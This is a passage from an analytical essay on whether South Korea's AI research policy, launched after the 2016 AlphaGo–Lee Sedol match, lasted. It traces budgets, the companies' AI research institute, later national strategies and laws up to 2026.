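But the reply depends on the April plan having had no substantial funding of its own. The ministry had already secured money for Exobrain, a long AI programme, without a national shock, and by early March it had assigned people to the new policy. If officials had already settled on a sum for the April plan, the match may have added much less than 256 billion won. The ministry's draft budget for the plan as of 8 March, the day before the first game, would show whether they had.

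## Whether the measures of 2016 lasted

According to the third view, the money the match added to Korean AI research made little difference because Park's government reacted in haste, favoured industry over universities and announced projects that soon faded. In March 2016, the month of the announcement, Korean researchers complained to Nature about the haste and the tilt towards industry. The ten years of policy since then provide some evidence about whether the projects faded.

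The complaint about haste fits the announcement better than the plan's contents, some of which ETRI had proposed in December 2015. The complaint about industry makes more sense for the new plan, which centred on a research institute owned by large companies. It doesn't fit the budget already in place. According to Dong-wook Lee, the state spent 89.7 billion won on AI research projects in 2016, and 87.9 percent of that went to basic research and early work on core technologies. Another 20.5 billion won paid for training.

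### Old projects under a new label

After the government announced its spending plans, ministries and companies began to compete fiercely for the research money. Lee, writing after August 2016, reported that some had presented existing projects as AI, while others had combined AI with established industries. As a researcher at KISTEP, Lee was well placed to notice this. But the paper names no projects and gives no sums, so it cannot show how common the practice was.

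A project in an established industry such as manufacturing might have been a sensible use of the funds even if it added machine learning to win a grant. The experts Lee surveyed ranked manufacturing and robots first among the uses of AI, yet these had received only 8.4 percent of the 2016 funding, about half as much as personal assistants, education and recommendation services.

If ministries relabelled existing work as AI, reported AI spending rose without any change in what researchers were doing. Relabelling would also make the policy look more durable than it was, because a ministry can keep a fashionable label after the original project has ended.

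Lee's experts wanted slower, less visible measures, such as long-term support for basic research and better conditions for people with doctorates. They advised against short courses and certificates, but the December master plan included both in big data. The government also favored measurable targets. It planned to train 6,500 experts in new industries in 2017 and put 20.2 billion won into joint AI projects with companies, according to Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future*.

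The plan also depended on companies investing, and many were unprepared. Korea Exposé cited a Hyundai Research Institute survey in which 90 percent of Korean firms knew little or nothing about the fourth industrial revolution and around 70 percent were not preparing for it. Im Il, a professor of information systems at Yonsei University, said Korean companies had experience catching up with market leaders but not leading, and wanted proof that they could make money. Im thought the government could support innovation but not lead it.

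### The companies' research institute

The institute opened in October 2016, some months late, as the 지능정보기술연구원, or Intelligent Information Technology Research Institute, and later became known as AIRI. Its seven backers were Samsung, LG, SK Telecom, KT, Naver, Hyundai Motor and Hanwha Life Insurance, and it was to be based in Pangyo Techno Valley, a technology district south of Seoul. Wisconsin's economic development agency told local businesses that might want to work with the institute that it would develop software for language, vision, spatial reasoning, emotion and creativity, and that the Korean government would contribute 150 million dollars over three years to its flagship projects (WEDC, 2016).

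At the exchange rate GovInsider used in March 2016, that was a little under 180 billion won, or nearly a fifth of the promised trillion. Companies that could afford their own laboratories would gain access to a large share of the public money, which gives some weight to the complaint about industry. Another weakness was that several of the backers competed with one another, so each had reason to keep its best data and engineers for itself.

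The institute outlasted Park's presidency. In April 2019 its director, Kim Jin-hyung, an emeritus professor at KAIST and a former head of SPRi, gave a presentation on software policy. By then it had a simpler Korean name, 인공지능연구원, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. It had lasted two and a half years, which is respectable for a project tied to a disgraced president. There is much less evidence that it became the "pivot" for the country's AI research that the ministry had wanted.

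The companies, meanwhile, built their own laboratories. LG, one of the joint institute's seven backers, founded LG AI Research in December 2020, as Kim Hyewon reported in *"Challenge the World's Difficult Problems Freely"*. Sixteen affiliates took part. LG planned to spend about 200 billion won over three years on research and on recruiting talent from around the world, slightly more than the state had promised the joint institute over the same length of time.

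The government also turned to universities. In July 2021 the science ministry chose a consortium led by Korea University to run an AI Innovation Hub, with 44.5 billion won in support. Minyoung Cha's *Korea University Consortium to Execute AI Innovation Hub Project* lists 215 participating institutions, including 57 universities and 119 companies. Three years later the ministry picked KAIST, Korea University, Yonsei University and POSTECH to run another research hub, a 36 billion won project described in Asia Economy's *AI G3 Leap*. The hubs went some way towards answering the researchers who had complained in 2016 that universities were losing out. The companies' institute was presumably not filling the role the ministry had given it, or there would have been less need for new hubs.

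A government document from February 2026 gives even more reason to doubt that 2016 was a pivot. The National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national action plan for 2026 to 2028, says that state institutes, private laboratories and universities are each doing their own small-scale research on advanced AI, and attributes this to a lack of concentrated investment and of any long-term research system. ETRI had made much the same complaint in 2015, before the match. The plan proposes a new "national superintelligence institute", which the science ministry was to establish by the end of 2026. The comparison with 2016 is slightly unfair, since the committee was concerned with systems far beyond anything officials had in mind then, but the state was again planning a central institute to bring scattered research together.

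### The 768 billion won project

On 10 August 2016, a strategy meeting at the Blue House, the president's office, approved nine National Strategy Projects. Besides AI, they covered virtual reality, self-driving vehicles, lightweight materials, smart cities, precision medicine, new biomedicines, carbon use and fine dust. The state was to spend 1.6 trillion won on them over ten years, and companies another 615 billion, according to Netmanias' *South Korea to invest $1.46 billion (KRW 1.6 trillion)* (2016). The AI project was budgeted at 768 billion won. That is 48 percent of the state's planned spending or, if the 768 billion includes company contributions, 35 percent of the combined total.

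The project's ten-year schedule overlapped with the March plan, which ended in 2020. If the government had spread the 768 billion won evenly over the ten years from 2017, it would have spent about 307 billion by the end of 2020 and 461 billion afterwards. The first sum is fairly close to Dong-wook Lee's estimate that the March plan would add roughly 256 billion won to existing spending. The government may therefore have meant to spend the March plan's new money mainly through this project. Adding the two announced sums together, for a total of nearly 1.8 trillion won, would probably count some of the money twice.

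These are announced sums, and ten years is a long time for any Korean programme to keep its budget. Park lost office less than eight months after the meeting. The project should be judged by how much the ministries paid out each year and what the researchers produced, which the announcements of August 2016 cannot show.

Some evidence suggests that the project lost its separate identity. The Government of the Republic of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), issued under President Moon Jae-in, lists earlier policy efforts, beginning with a committee set up in November 2017. The list mentions neither the August 2016 project nor Park's two plans. But Moon had come to power after Park's impeachment and had little reason to advertise her work, and his officials may well have continued the research under another heading.

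### What survived the change of president

The best evidence against the third view comes from Moon's first years in office. During the 2017 election campaign, he proposed a committee on the fourth industrial revolution. His rival Ahn Cheol-soo, who had made his fortune in software, objected that it would be an instrument of top-down control. Moon won and created the committee. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), a history of Korean AI governance, says the committee's purpose was to implement the December master plan. That plan, which President Park's ministries had finished less than three weeks after her impeachment, thus became part of Moon's programme.

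The committee's name and its first big plan, I-KOREA 4.0, came from the World Economic Forum's slogan rather than from the match. The "intelligent information" vocabulary of 2016 also survived. In 2018 the science ministry and two other bodies issued a charter and guidelines on ethics for an "intelligent information society", again to carry out a task in the 2016 master plan. The guidelines set out the principles of publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. Do Hyun Park and colleagues point out that the content of these principles is now in Article 62 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the 2020 law that replaced Korea's older framework law on informatization.

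In May 2018 the government adopted an AI research strategy worth 2.2 trillion won over five years, with a target of 5,000 specialists. Like the March 2016 plan, it prioritized technology. Do Hyun Park and colleagues note that official reports from that period gave relatively little attention to ethics and public acceptance.

The 2019 strategy was much broader, with 100 tasks for ministries across the government. It still included a task on brain research, and its measures on unemployment benefits, retraining and AI ethics were close to the social measures in the master plan. Moon's speech at the front of the document mentions AlphaGo, but the government's explanation of why Korea needs a strategy focuses on other countries: American technology, Chinese capital and data, German manufacturing, and Japan's use of AI to cope with an ageing population. The government was still worried about falling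 behind, and estimated that Korean AI technology stood at 82 percent of the American level.

Legislation took longer. Members of the National Assembly proposed a Framework Act on an Intelligent Information Society in February 2017 and at least five more bills on AI, robots or the fourth industrial revolution by November 2019. Do Hyun Park and colleagues found the aims of some of these bills vague or contradictory. All the bills lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in May 2020. The government had likewise drafted an ethics charter for robots in 2007 but never adopted it.

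Interest in regulation revived after a controversy over Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a female student that the company ScatterLab launched in December 2020. It attracted hundreds of thousands of users within weeks, then produced discriminatory remarks and disclosed personal data. The privacy regulator fined the company in April 2021. Do Hyun Park and colleagues argue that the AlphaGo match had left Koreans with a positive impression of AI overall, and that Lee Luda first confronted them with its potential for harm. Later bills borrowed the idea of "high-risk AI" from the European Union. The National Assembly passed a general law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Neither this law nor the one of 2020 helps much in deciding whether the match was a cause, because the text of a statute doesn't usually include its origins. The sequence of events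 suggests that the match helped to put legislation on the agenda, while the chatbot and the European example did more to shape the rules.

The announced sums, meanwhile, grew enormously.

| Announcement | Amount | Average per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March plan, 2016 | 1 trillion won over five years | 0.2 trillion | AI research, broadly defined |
| AI research strategy, 2018 | 2.2 trillion won over five years | 0.44 trillion | AI research and training |
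| Budget for 2020 | 1.7 trillion won | 1.7 trillion | Data, networks and AI |
| Lee Jae-myung's campaign pledge, 2025 | 100 trillion won over five years | 20 trillion | The national AI drive as a whole |
| Budget for 2026 | Nearly 10 trillion won | Nearly 10 trillion | AI programmes across the government |

The rows count different things, and the figure for 2025 is an election promise, so the table does not show that the state's effort grew fifty-fold between 2016 and 2026. The figures do rule out the strongest version of the third view, in which AI was a passing enthusiasm that Korean governments dropped once the shock had worn off. It remains unclear whether the match still influenced the spending by the end of the period.

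### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the newer reasons

From 2023 on, officials usually pointed to more recent events to explain new AI measures. With ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, the public had seen a far more useful kind of AI than a Go program. In May 2024, when announcing a new body to study AI's risks, the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, spoke of "another wave of innovation" driven by companies such as OpenAI and Google (*Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*, 2024).

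Moon's successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, launched a Presidential Committee on AI that September. According to *Korean companies pledge to invest 65 trillion won in AI*, Yoon also announced a national computing centre worth about 2 trillion won, to be built with private partners, and companies promised to invest 65 trillion won by 2027.

The closest parallel to March 2016 came in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with a cheap and capable model. On 20 February the National AI Committee took up a plan for more computing power, better models and more specialists. The background section of the committee's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025) says that the "DeepSeek storm" opened a new phase of competition in which Korea needs stronger policy and financial support. It puts Korean models at least a year behind American ones. As in 2016, the government responded to a foreign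 program within weeks with a plan to catch up, which suggests that Korean officials respond readily to such shocks. It also weakens the claim that the match was indispensable, because a later shock might have had a similar effect.

Lee Jae-myung, president since June 2025, wants Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The Strategist's *Lee Jae-myung's AI aspirations for South Korea may be too ambitious* (2025) doubted that he could do it, citing limited funding and a shortage of talent. The criticisms of 2016 have also returned. Bizhankook's *Government-led AI Bubble?* reported concern about waste in the 2026 budget, with several ministries competing for the same initiatives and 14 projects exempt from preliminary feasibility studies. The AI project of August 2016 had to go through such a study.

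In December 2025 a columnist in Asia Economy recalled earlier national enthusiasms for entrepreneurship, biotechnology, nanotechnology, green growth and the "creative" economy. The columnist argued that hastily made initiatives are especially short-lived and saw no reason to expect AI to be an exception. The record since 2016 partly supports this. Three presidents in a row set up their own committees, and the label changed from intelligent information to the fourth industrial revolution to AI. But the spending continued through each change of label, which was not true of Park's "creative economy".

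### The tenth anniversary

Officials and Google DeepMind both made use of the anniversary in 2026. Demis Hassabis appeared with Lee Sedol, the science ministry held a forum, and the government and the company reached an agreement in April.

These commemorations are no better evidence of causation than the earlier speeches. Google DeepMind has an interest in presenting its program as a turning point, particularly in a country where it wants partners. The ministry benefits from being seen to have recognised an important technology early. After ChatGPT, the match also looks in hindsight like the beginning of something much larger, and it would probably have received far less attention in 2026 if AI had stalled.

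The action plan of February 2026 is better evidence of officials' concerns, because they wrote it to assign work to ministries. It contains 326 recommendations, most of them with deadlines. The committee's background summary cites the AI plans that the United States and China published in July 2025 but does not mention AlphaGo, although the anniversary was only weeks away. This omission proves little, since even a real cause would drop out of policy documents after ten years.

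Accounts still differ on when South Korea's national AI policy began. *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*, a report by an American research centre, opens with Lee Sedol's defeat and the trillion won announced two days later. NIA (2025), the Korean state agency that helped write the 2018 ethics guidelines, dates the country's first national AI strategy to 2019.
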